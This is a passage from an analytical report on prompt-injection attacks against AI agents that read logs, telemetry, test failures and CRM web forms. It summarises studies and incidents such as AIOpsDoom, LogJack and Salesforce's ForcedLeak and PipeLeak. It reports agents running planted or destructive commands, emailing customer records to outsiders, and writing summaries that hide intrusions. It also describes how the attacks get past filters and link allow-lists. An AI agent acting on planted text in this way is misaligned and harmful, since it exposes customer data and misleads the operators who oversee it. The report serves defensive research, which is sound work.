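Pasquini and colleagues automated the attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom, which finds an application's public inputs and tries the planted text in each. Many attempts leave no trace. The tool produced about 75 tainted records per 100 requests on a social network, 22 on a hotel booking site and fewer than 6 on an online shop. The attack still succeeded more often on the shop than on the hotel site, so a low yield evidently doesn't protect an application. Failed requests also help the attack, because enough of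 them will set off an alert and start the agent while the planted text is recent.

### A false diagnosis instead of an order

Attackers who use prompt injection often plant instructions to drop the current task and do something else. Pasquini told CyberWire that his team began with standard phrases of this kind and had almost no success. They then tried text that gave a plausible but false cause for the errors the agent was investigating, followed by a harmful remedy. This text contained no instruction to abandon the task.

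The paper calls this "adversarial reward-hacking". In reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving what its designers wanted. Pasquini's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dust it collects, so it keeps dropping the same dust and picking it up again. In the attack, the outsider supplies the shortcut. "False diagnosis" is plainer and probably more accurate, because the agent has accepted bad evidence rather than exploited a flaw in how it is scored.

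Much of the existing protection is aimed at orders, but a false diagnosis reads like information about the system, so training a model to discount instructions in tool output may not help. Filters that look for prompt injection have the same difficulty. Of the three that Pasquini and colleagues tried, two flagged none of the false diagnoses and the third caught 15%. Tenet's fake Sentry report, with its supposed fix, was also closer to a false diagnosis than to an order, which may partly explain why telling agents to ignore untrusted data helped so little.

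The researchers also took ten generic injection phrases from public sources, attached a harmful remedy to each, and ran each one three times. None succeeded, and in about half the runs the agent recognised that someone was attacking the system and suggested countermeasures. The published percentages fit 28 runs better than the 30 described, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. With the same application, agent and model, false diagnoses succeeded in all 15 trials.

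However, this comparison changes both the kind of text and how well it fits the incident. The generic orders were well-known phrases unrelated to the incident, whereas a model had written the false diagnoses to suit the application and the alert. A tailored order might have done much better. In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) put orders into plain-text logs telling agents to report a failing system as healthy, and GPT-4o complied in 41 of 50 trials. Misreporting a system's health is a smaller step than installing software, which could explain some of the gap. But the result shows that operations agents aren't immune to orders, even if false diagnoses are harder to recognise.

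Agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text hadn't included, and added it to its explanation. An engineer reviewing that proposal would see an accurate detail that an outsider was unlikely to know, and might reasonably take it as a sign that the agent had investigated properly.

### What 180 trials found

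The researchers used AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs complete applications and gives agents realistic faults to resolve. They attacked its social network, online shop and hotel booking site. They tested two agent frameworks, the software that manages a model's steps and tools. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash adds workflow supervision and lessons from past failures. Each framework ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

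The outsider wanted the agent to apply one of three remedies: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. That made 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each five times on freshly installed machines, for a total of 180 trials.

A trial counted as a success if another model, o4-mini, judged that the agent's remedy matched the one the outsider wanted. The researchers checked 20 of o4-mini's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, although a sample that small could miss an error rate of up to about one in seven. The measure covers only the agent's proposal. Where an engineer has to approve the fix, the success rate would also depend on how often engineers approve such proposals, which the study didn't test.

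By this measure, the attack succeeded in 162 of 180 trials, or 90%. The run-by-run results in the longer version of the paper by Pasquini and colleagues give these totals:

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Online shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Hotel booking | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| All three | 86 of 90 | 76 of 90 |

Both versions of the paper state a success rate of 82% for the hotel site, but a chart in the conference version shows 13 failures in 60 trials, which would make it 78%. The run-by-run results show 11 failures, which matches the 82%.

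Pasquini and colleagues attribute the hotel site's lower rate to the form of the planted text. The site recorded outsiders' text only in traces, as part of a web address, where codes replace spaces and some punctuation. The table suggests that this mattered mainly for GPT-4.1, which accounts for nearly all of the drop. GPT-4o accepted the garbled diagnosis as often as it accepted the shop's version.

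The researchers say that GPT-4.1 was more likely to notice that the records looked malformed. If so, it may have been reacting to the text's appearance more than checking whether the diagnosis was true. On the other two applications, where the text wasn't garbled in this way, the attack fooled GPT-4.1 in 55 of 60 trials.

GPT-4.1 with Flash was the most resistant pairing, but the attack still succeeded in 37 of 45 trials. In further tests of that pairing, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials when the agent ran on a schedule with no alert to prompt it, and in all 10 trials when failed logins triggered the alert.

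The two model versions tested date from August 2024 and April 2025, so the 90% figure is a poor estimate for an agent that a company would deploy today. The rate fell from 96% with GPT-4o to 84% with GPT-4.1, which gives some reason to expect lower rates from later models. *LogJack* (2026) covers newer models and commercial filters. Even a much lower rate could be a serious problem for an agent with administrator rights, because an outsider can try many times with little effort.

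The trials didn't include commercial operations products either. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier, 2025) drew attention to the study, and a reader asked whether the attack would work on platforms such as Datadog and Dynatrace, since telemetry is usually processed before anyone uses it. In the hotel results, heavy distortion made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it, which partly answers the question. A platform that shortens records or drops whole fields might resist the attack better.

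### How AIOpsShield works

Before the agent reads the telemetry, the researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, removes text that outsiders could have written. It does not try to judge whether the text is malicious.

Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, explain that this depends on three assumptions. An application must produce a limited set of record types that its owner can know in advance. The records must have enough structure for a program to pick out their parts. The agent must be able to do its job without the outsiders' text. They regard the first two assumptions as straightforward to verify, but say the third needed an experiment.

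The defender prepares the shield before putting the agent to work:

1. The defender runs AIOpsDoom on its own application, with a harmless, unique marker in place of planted text. Staff can add any public inputs they know the tool has missed.
2. AIOpsShield searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including encoded versions of it. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider could have put text.
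3. For each kind of record that contains the marker, it creates a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. It labels the varying parts, for example as a time or a user name, and flags the ones that held the marker as untrusted.
4. Once the agent is running, the shield checks the telemetry and command output that the agent requests. When a record matches a template, the shield replaces the untrusted parts with placeholders and passes on the rest.

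The third step is the most delicate. Ordinary code can make templates for strictly formatted data, but a language model has to write the matching patterns for loosely worded logs, and an outsider might find text that a careless pattern misses. To reduce that risk, the tool gives the model five copies of each record with random characters in place of the marker, then tests the resulting pattern and has the model write another if it fails. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the patterns, because the tests can't guarantee that the patterns are correct for every input.

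For example, when a customer mistypes her user name and the login fails, the application records the time, the login service, the name she typed, and a message that no such user is registered. The template treats the name as untrusted because the marker appeared in that position during preparation. The agent receives the record with "User 12" in place of the name and everything else unchanged.

If she makes the same mistake again, the agent sees "User 12" again, because each distinct value keeps the same placeholder across sessions. The agent can then tell one person failing 20 times from 20 people failing once, which may be all it needs to know about a login problem. The original record stays in the log for engineers to read.

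If an outsider types a false diagnosis into the same box, the shield treats it exactly as it treated the typing mistake, and the agent learns only that "User 13" isn't registered. The outsider therefore gains nothing by making the diagnosis more persuasive. A filter, by contrast, has to recognise the text as an attack, and the filters in the study mostly failed to do so.

### No successful attacks, and a narrow test of usefulness

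The preparation produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. The researchers then repeated their attacks against protected agents, and none of the attacks succeeded.

That is a large change from 90%, but the test favoured the defence. AIOpsDoom found the inputs that the templates had to cover and then carried out the attacks. If it missed an input during preparation, it would probably miss it during the attack too. The result shows that replacement works on the inputs the tool can find, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool finds them all. A stronger test would use a different attack tool, or people who knew how the shield worked and had time to look for gaps.

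The researchers also checked whether agents could still do their jobs without the outsiders' text. They gave a Flash agent running GPT-4.1 twelve AIOpsLab tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it. The difference isn't statistically significant, as the researchers say, and they conclude that the shield doesn't limit agents in practice.

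The test is too small and too narrow to support such a broad conclusion. In five of the twelve tasks the agent failed every time, with or without the shield, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any loss. If we treat the runs as independent, the totals are compatible with a fall in the success rate of up to about 25 percentage points. The results for each task were almost identical with and without the shield, so the real effect on these tasks was probably much smaller.

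The choice of faults is a bigger limitation. All twelve tasks came from only two faults, an unregistered database user and a service set to the wrong network port. Both lie inside the system, so text from outsiders is unlikely to help diagnose them. The test therefore shows that the shield does little harm when the text it removes is irrelevant, which is easier to achieve than doing little harm when that text is needed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the defence blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance, but leaves out this qualification.

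### What the templates can miss

Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage in finding inputs, because they can read the application's source code and telemetry while an outsider usually has to guess. This argument is persuasive for software that a company wrote itself. Most applications also contain third-party components, which write their own logs and which the company may know much less well.

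A new release of an application can also add an error message that no template covers, so the company would have to repeat the preparation after each release or accept a gap until it does. An outsider needs to find only one gap, but without access to the telemetry they couldn't easily tell when they had found it.

Some records may have no structure that a template can capture, and the researchers acknowledge that the shield might not fully clean them. Withholding these records from the agent would be safer, but the agent might then lack the free-form error messages that explain unusual failures.

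The shield also covers only telemetry and the output of commands. An agent that starts work from a user's ticket has to read the ticket, and the paper notes that an outsider who can file one has the most control over what the agent is told and when. Replacing the user's words with placeholders wouldn't help, because it would leave almost no information in the ticket. The shield doesn't protect against malicious tools added to the agent either.

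To address these remaining risks, Pasquini told CyberWire that companies should restrict what agents can do and require a person to confirm high-stakes actions. Both measures would limit the damage if planted text got through. But a person may be less likely to catch a false diagnosis than an obviously strange command, because the researchers designed the harmful remedies to resemble ordinary repairs.

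### When the removed text is the evidence

Sometimes an outsider's text causes the incident. Suppose a booking site crashes whenever a guest's name contains an unusual character. With the shield in place, the agent could see that "Guest 40" triggers the crash every time, but not what is different about the name. It might still narrow the fault down to the code that handles names, but it would have to guess the rest unless an engineer looked at the original record.

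*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studies models that classify and summarise security logs, where the text an intruder sent is often the best evidence of what they were trying to do. A company searching its logs for attempts to exploit Log4Shell, for instance, has to look at what people put in their requests. Replacing all of that text would protect the model from planted text, but it would also hide the attacks the model was supposed to find.

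Pandey and Bhujang tried a milder approach, labelling the fields as untrusted and removing only phrases that looked like planted instructions. They counted an injection as successful if the model dismissed or played down a real attack, or advised against acting on it. With GPT-4o mini, the average success rate fell from 27% to 13%, with 120 malicious records in each condition. But planted text that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority still distorted 35% of summaries. Removing only selected phrases also means having to decide which text is suspicious, a problem that AIOpsShield avoids.

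Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over readily to AI systems in security operations. Their defence will probably carry over less well, because its third assumption is often false there.

A possible compromise is to leave outsiders' text out of what the agent reads by default but let the agent request it. In He and Yu's proposed design, applications record changes in a fixed format and store free text separately, leaving a reference that the agent can open. In tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, planted instructions succeeded in 39 of 50 trials with plain-text logs, 31 of 50 with a common structured format, and none of 50 with each of two versions of the new design.

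In 48 of those 50 trials, the agent reached its diagnosis without opening the stored text. This gives some support to the assumption that operations agents usually don't need it, at least for the faults tested, such as crashes, memory leaks and slow network connections. But it also leaves only two trials per version that tested what happens when an agent does read the text. In those trials, a label marked the text as untrusted, and the model ignored the orders.

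The planted text in these trials consisted of orders, and the models were as old as those in the earlier study. An "untrusted" label may help a model disregard an order, but it isn't enough for an agent to determine whether the explanation in a crash report is true. He and Yu acknowledge that once an agent opens the text, the label reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that the text will influence it.

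## Cloud and security logs: how models and filters compared

The operations agents in those trials ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all fairly old by 2026. In April 2026 Harsh Shah, an independent researcher, gave similar work to eight models, including Anthropic's then-recent Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Shah's benchmark, *LogJack*, also tested whether commercial filters could detect the planted text.

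### Eight models read the same logs

The benchmark has 42 records in a real Amazon cloud account, including application logs, error reports and the output of software builds. Ten are harmless, and the other 32 contain planted text, often presenting a command as the official fix for the error. Most of the planted text therefore resembles the false diagnoses in the previous section more than an explicit instruction. The planted commands would, for example, widen someone's permissions or copy data out, and six would run an outsider's code.

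Each model worked as a debugging agent with three tools for reading records and two for running commands. Shah's software intercepted the commands, so none of them took effect. Shah used three system prompts. The "active" prompt told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt told it to execute any fix it identified. Each model read each record five times under each prompt, so the 32 attack records gave 160 trials for each combination of model and prompt.

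On the main measure, a trial counts as a successful attack only if the model's first dangerous command matches the planted one word for word. The table gives the number of trials with each outcome. The fourth column of figures covers the passive prompt, and the others cover the active prompt.

| Model | Ran the planted command (of 160) | Ran any dangerous command (of 160) | Flagged the planted text (of 160) | Ran the planted command when told not to fix anything (of 160) | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless record (of 50) |
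|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 138 | 159 | 0 | 48 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 141 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 100 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 53 | 66 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 25 | 92 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19 | 68 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 25 | 128 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 31 | 115 | 0 | 0 |

Llama, an open model from Meta, ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, and Sonnet 4.6 never did. The choice of model matters a great deal, but a company can't assume that a new model will ignore the command. Qwen3 Coder Next is about as recent as the two Claude models and ran it in a third of its trials.

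GPT-4o did much better here than against the false diagnoses in the previous section. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, because a model that reworded Shah's command would not count as hijacked. The false diagnoses also fit the specific application and alert.

When told not to execute fixes, seven of the eight models almost never ran the planted command, but Llama still ran it in 30% of trials. The agent kept its command tools under this prompt, so its safety depended on the model following the instruction. Shah recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs, and a Llama agent without command tools couldn't have run the planted command.

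The encouraged prompt had less predictable effects. On the six records designed to make the model run outside code, GPT-4o ran it in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, while Llama ran it in 19, down from 29. Neither Claude model ran outside code under any prompt.

Shah built this agent for the test and gave it tools that accept any command. A commercial product might allow fewer commands or ask a person first, which would lower the rates.

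### How to read a zero

Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the planted commands in 160 trials, but its true rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, 160 trials would produce no successes about 20% of the time. *LogJack* reports a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 2.3%, and at that rate the chance of seeing no successes would be about one in 40. An outsider who could get 100 independent attempts to the agent would then have about a 90% chance of at least one success.

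The interval treats the 160 trials as independent, but Shah used only 32 records and repeated each one five times. Repeated trials of one record often agree. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one record in all five trials and obeyed another in all five. If the repeats added no information, the effective sample size would be 32 and the upper limit would be about 11%. The right upper limit is probably between that and the one calculated from 160 trials.

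The zero also depends partly on when Shah's software stopped each trial. It did so at the first dangerous command, and in 31 trials that command wasn't the planted one. Sonnet might have run the planted command later in some of those trials. Leaving them out would raise the 2.3% limit only to 2.8%.

A larger uncertainty is what a different attacker would write. Shah wrote all the records by hand, and an outsider with a particular target might work much harder on the wording. Tenet reported that its Cloudflare attack succeeded about nine times in ten against the same model, Sonnet 4.6. The two tests used different text, tools and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to call the model either safe or unsafe in general.

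### Noticing planted text without resisting it

Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of its 160 trials but ran dangerous commands of its own in 31. Shah concludes that detection and resistance are separate abilities. Comparing the two Claude models supports this, since Opus 4.6 flagged the text more often than Sonnet did but also ran the planted command in 14 trials. A model flags an attack by writing about it and runs a command by calling a tool, and writing the warning does not guarantee that the model won't make the call.

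Sonnet's totals don't show that it flagged the text and ran dangerous commands in the same trials. They add up to 146, so it could have done the two in separate trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer example. It identified a record as suspicious and removed the part of the command that would have sent data to an outside address, but it still issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

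A command labeled "dangerous" isn't always harmful. Shah's software labeled commands by matching them to text patterns, such as those for changing permissions or reading credentials, and Shah acknowledges that nobody has validated the patterns. Some of Sonnet's 31 dangerous commands may have been reasonable steps in an investigation. But Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted text, or the incidents it described, probably prompted them.

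The benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026) counts an agent as compromised only if the injected text influences what it does or decides. An agent that names the injection and declines to follow it has not been compromised. This rule seems sensible, but a language model has to apply it by reading a record of each run. For the full set of runs, that judge was GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the models tested.

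### Agents that obey harmless logs

The ten harmless records describe realistic errors. Some report resolved incidents and list the steps staff have already taken. A sensible agent would not repeat those steps, since doing so could easily break a system that now works. Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials with the harmless records. *LogJack* reasonably concludes that an agent running every command it reads in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

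Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18% of trials with harmless records (9 of 50) and 16% of trials with planted text. Planted text did not raise the rate, but it did affect which commands Opus chose, since 14 of the 25 matched the planted ones exactly. The column for "any dangerous command" is therefore not a reliable measure of successful attacks, because some models intervene often even without planted text.

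With the passive prompt, no model ran a dangerous command after a harmless record.

### Filters that missed text inside a log

Cloud companies sell filters that scan text for prompt injection before a model acts on it. Shah ran everything the agents read through several such filters without blocking any of it, so the filters didn't affect the other results. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attack records, the most blatant one. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one, and wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's Bedrock filter doesn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it offers no protection against attacks that arrive in them.

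According to Shah, the filters caught the same text when it appeared without the surrounding log, but the paper gives no counts for this. Shah attributes the difference to the filters being trained mainly on blunt orders, and to the timestamps, service names and error codes that make a planted command look like routine operations. Length may also matter, because a planted command is a small part of a long log.

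If the surrounding text is the problem, a company could split each record into its fields and scan them separately. Shah didn't test this, and a determined outsider might get around it. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) spread planted text across several log entries so that a filter checking one entry at a time would miss it. The model read the entries together, and the attack succeeded 76.4% of the time.

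Shah reported Model Armor's misses to Google, which replied that ways around its safety filters are "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". This suggests that customers shouldn't treat the filter as a firm security barrier. However, the reply concerns what Google's reward programme pays for, so it doesn't mean that Google considers the problem unimportant.

### How a read-only assistant can hide an intrusion

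Planted text can do serious harm even if an agent can't run commands. Pandey and Bhujang study security assistants that only write text for an analyst to read and can't run commands, call tools or alter the logs.

An intruder mainly wants to keep the analyst from noticing the attack. The request that attempts a break-in can also contain text that affects how a model describes the attempt. If the model calls it routine, the analyst may close the alert, which gives the intruder more time. The false source addresses in LevelBlue's examples would at least have given the analyst something to investigate.

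Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial log entries and planted four kinds of text in the malicious ones. The first was a direct order to the model to disregard its instructions. The second was written as if it came from someone senior in the security team. The third imitated the log's own formatting, so that the entry seemed to end and a verdict seemed to follow it. The fourth only looked encoded.

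They tested each kind with no defence and with three defences. The first only labelled every field as untrusted data. The second used both the labels and the phrase removal described in the previous section, and the third used the labels and limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table shows how often the model's summary left out the attack, played it down or concluded that it was harmless. Each figure is based on 120 malicious entries.

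| Planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels, suspicious phrases removed | Labels, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Apparently encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Poor summarizing alone is unlikely to explain the failures. No test left out the planted text, but in the tests shown in the bottom row, the model received the same kinds of malicious entries with ineffective text added, and none of its summaries counted as a failure.

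The scoring seems a little rough. Pandey and Bhujang report that none of the summaries swayed by imitated formatting explicitly called an entry benign, but the one they quote does. Such an error would affect how the failures are classified more than the total number of failures.

Attacks succeeded least often against fixed answers, at an average of 11.8% across all tasks and kinds of text. But when attacks imitated formatting in summaries, removing suspicious phrases worked better, with a success rate of 27% compared with 38% for fixed answers, though the gap might be due to chance. Fixed answers can stop a model from repeating an intruder's words, but not from choosing the wrong answer after reading them.

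When the model had only to label each entry, direct orders failed every time, with or without a defence. Stock phrases also failed in the study by Pasquini and colleagues, so a company that tests its assistant only with such phrases will learn very little. False authority worked best on this task, getting 68% of malicious entries labelled benign with no defence, 15% with labelled fields, and 33% with both labelled fields and fixed answers. Adding fixed answers therefore seems to have made things worse. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the answers tips more decisions towards "benign", but they didn't test this.

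The researchers also asked the model to recommend a response. With no defence, imitated formatting led it to advise against acting on a real attack in 39% of cases.

All of these figures come from GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024, so 96% is a poor guide to what a current assistant would do. Karanjai and colleagues tested three models in commercial use on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contained planted text. With no special defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. The highest rate for any model was 88.2%, so none can have been below about 74%. Combining an input filter, a stricter prompt and checks on the output reduced the rate to 8.4%. The attacks had four aims, including hiding activity, raising false alarms and extracting information, so the average isn't a rate for hidden intrusions alone.

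Repeated attempts help an attacker who wants a command to run, because one success is enough. They help less with hiding an intrusion, which usually leaves several records, because one accurate description from the model is enough to make the analyst suspicious. This protection is weaker if the model summarises all the records together, because text planted in one could change how it describes the rest.

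Analysts may also find these failures hard to recognise. For *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at DEF CON 34, Sophena Wilson built an agent that sorts alerts and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. A single field under an outsider's control could change the agent's verdict while its reasoning remained coherent. Wilson advises teams to watch for wrongly closed alerts first, then unnecessary escalations. That order makes sense because a person sees an unnecessary escalation and can correct it, whereas nobody may ever look at a closed alert again. The poster's abstract gives no success rate.

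The test in the opening section is whether the agent that reads a store can act or send data out. Closing an alert has to count as acting, even though the agent only assigns a label.

### Whether the planted text reaches the model

Pandey and Bhujang gave the model one log entry at a time. In practice, a search step often picks the entries most relevant to an analyst's question and passes only those to the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tests an attack on five small open models that summarise entries selected this way. The planted text was meant to make the model direct the analyst to an address the attacker controlled, and it succeeded in 362 of 2,250 trials (16.1%).

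That average combines very different results, each from 250 trials. With ten log entries, one of which carried the planted text, the attack succeeded 60.4% of the time. With 50 entries, the search step still returned the planted text every time, but no model followed it. With 100 entries, the success rate was also zero, but the search step never returned the planted text, so the models never saw it. An earlier round of the project's tests couldn't distinguish between models ignoring the text and never seeing it, so its zeros were impossible to interpret.

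However, a large log isn't a dependable defence, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious events and an outsider can write text that resembles what they are likely to look for. Emerging Evaluations Project also points out that small organisations may have the shortest logs and the fewest people to check a summary.

A real logging system may also remove some planted text during processing. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a DEF CON 34 poster from Salesforce, John Seymour catalogued the outsider-controlled fields that survive collection into a working security log system. Seymour then tested whether text in each field reached and steered the agents that read it. This could fill the largest gap in the other studies, which mostly used logs that the researchers wrote or generated themselves. But the published abstract doesn't list the fields, name the agents or give any success rates,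 so other researchers can't yet check the work or build on it.

LevelBlue's Windows log example provides a little evidence about a large vendor's product. LevelBlue has since revealed that the vendor was Microsoft, which decided that the problem did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

### A customer's note in a failed test

Outsiders' text can also turn up in records that seem internal. Developers use programs such as Cypress to test websites automatically. When a test fails, Cypress reports the expected result and what the page displayed. If the page displayed something a customer had typed, the failure message includes the customer's words.

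Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, tested this with a small orders page and a 407-character delivery note. The note contained instructions for any AI assistant reading it to leave the failure out of its summary, send the failure's details to an outside address and use tools it didn't need. Across 55 runs in November 2026, one of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, and the other two did so in 12 and 9.

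Each model read the same note repeatedly, so these figures measure how consistently it responded to that note and are weak evidence of how it would respond to others. Mikhalev has made the code for the set-up public, which should make the test easier to repeat than Seymour's or Wilson's. The set-up is a demonstration system that no company uses.

Every attempt failed in the end because of limits outside the models. The agent held no passwords or keys, read the test results through one restricted channel and posted its summary through another. According to one of the project's design records, the program that posts the summary writes the facts itself, presumably so that the model can't hide a failed test by leaving it out.

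The two more resistant models still copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. *INFUSE* doesn't count quoting planted text as a compromise, and a person reading the summary might just find the note odd. But the summary can also carry the note to another agent, much as Seer passed a planted fix to Cursor.

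## Web forms and support tickets: the Salesforce flaw of 2025 and later findings

Unlike the agent in Mikhalev's test, agents that handle sales enquiries and support requests usually have access to a lot of private data. They can search customer records, and many can also send email or produce web links. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at three security firms used messages from outsiders to make such agents disclose those records.

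### Why enquiry forms have a long open field

Companies keep details of customers and possible sales in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, and Salesforce sells one of the most widely used. Its Web-to-Lead feature lets a company offer an enquiry form to website visitors or conference attendees. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that each submission becomes a lead in the CRM.

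Most of the fields hold short values that a program can check, such as phone numbers. The Description field has to be more permissive because people use it to explain what they want in their own words. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team, puts the field's limit at about 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words.

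Few genuine enquiries need that much room, so a shorter limit would inconvenience few people. It would make long, multi-step instructions harder to plant, but short text can work too, as Mikhalev's delivery note did.

Vanessa Tabbert, a sales director at Salesforce, says the company has agents follow up enquiries because tens of thousands of people fill in a form on its website every day and it could never hire enough staff to contact them all. An agent has to read what these people wrote to send a useful reply.

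### ForcedLeak

Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, found a way to use the form to steal data from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. It reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September under the name ForcedLeak, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes Noma's account at length.

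An outsider submits an enquiry with instructions planted in the Description field, which Noma chose because it accepts long text. The CRM stores the enquiry, and nothing happens until an employee asks Agentforce about that lead. The agent then reads the record and follows the planted instructions as well as the employee's. In Noma's demonstration, the agent collected email addresses from the CRM and added them to a request for an image on an outside server. The request delivers the data to whoever runs that server.

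Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the last step by limiting the domains from which its pages could load images and other material. But the policy still allowed a domain that had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5.

The accounts give no success rate. Noma also wrote the employee's question, refining it until it looked like an ordinary business request and made the agent process the planted text. An employee who worded the question differently might not have set off the attack. But staff often ask about new leads, and an outsider can submit more than one enquiry.

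Noma also points out that Agentforce answered a general-knowledge question unrelated to Salesforce data, and treats this as a sign of weak limits on what the agent would do. The answer is weak evidence of that, much weaker than the disclosure, because an assistant could answer trivia and still refuse to disclose customer records.

The attack also shows a gap in the advice to make agents read-only, which IANS gave after the Cloudflare demonstration. The Agentforce agent only had to read customer data and produce an answer containing a link to an image, without changing a record or running a command. A company can't take back a customer list once someone else has it, though it can restore a DNS record that an agent has changed.

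### Which failure Salesforce repaired

ForcedLeak required two failures: the agent followed an attacker's instructions as though an employee had written them, and the system let data be sent to an address the attacker controlled.

Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and later regained control of the expired domain. On 8 September it began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce and its Einstein AI features. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that the system blocks any agent-generated link to a domain that isn't on the list. Administrators therefore had to add every outside domain their agents legitimately used, such as those hosting images or another company's documentation.

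Both changes concern how data leaves. The Hacker News quotes a Salesforce alert that describes the list as a defence against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The company told reporters that its patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". It didn't claim that its agents would stop following instructions written in a lead.

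This was a reasonable place to start, because ordinary code can check every link against a list. OpenAI describes similar limits to its own link safeguards, which it says stop an agent from quietly leaking data through a web address but don't guarantee that the content the agent reads is trustworthy.

A list of trusted addresses can still go out of date, as happened with ForcedLeak. Salesforce can watch its own domains, but its customers now add others, and they may not notice when a supplier lets one lapse. PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, also warns customers against wildcards, single entries that approve a whole group of addresses.

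Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious text. Anything an outsider planted before September would still have been in the database, and the agent could read it when an employee asked about that lead. Noma also recommended validating the fields strictly and using software to detect prompt injection. Validation works well for phone numbers but does little for a field that has to accept ordinary prose, and the commercial filters in Shah's tests missed nearly all the planted text they scanned.

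### The data leaves by email

On 15 April 2026 Capsule Security, another company that sells protection for agents, published a second attack on Agentforce, which it named PipeLeak. Like the first, it began with planted text in a public lead form and an employee who asked the agent to review the lead. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the agent then retrieved lead records and emailed them to an outsider.

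The list of trusted addresses didn't stop the attack, because it governs links and the agent used an email tool that the company had given it. Noma had said that theft "would have been impossible" without bypassing the content security policy. PipeLeak shows that this wasn't true of Agentforce in general, although it was true of the route Noma tested.

Capsule's agent could also disclose many records at once. Naor Paz, the company's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the tests never reached a limit on how much the agent would send (*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, 2026). The employee saw no sign that data had been sent. Salesforce offers a monitoring feature that can block an agent's request for an unusually large amount of data. But a company has to set up the blocking policy itself, and it wouldn't stop an outsider who asked only for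 the ten biggest deals.

Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection worked but called the email route "configuration-specific", because customers could choose to have a person approve the agent's actions. Paz replied that an agent isn't really an agent if a human has to approve every operation. But a company could let the agent search, summarise and update records freely, and require approval only when it emails an outsider. The person approving would see a list of customers addressed to a stranger, which should be easier to spot than a false diagnosis in an error log. Paz's objection is stronger when the agent's job is to write to thousands of people a day, as Salesforce's own sales agent does, because nobody could check all of its messages carefully.

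Reports differ on what Salesforce then changed. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that both companies patched their flaws. VentureBeat, relying on Capsule, reported that Salesforce had closed the link route but not the email one. Timing most likely explains the difference. Claw Times, a secondary source, reports that Salesforce later told VentureBeat it had fixed the specific scenario and now required human confirmation by default for email actions. If so, Salesforce accepted much of Capsule's complaint about insecure defaults, and again limited how data could leave.

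### A way past the list itself

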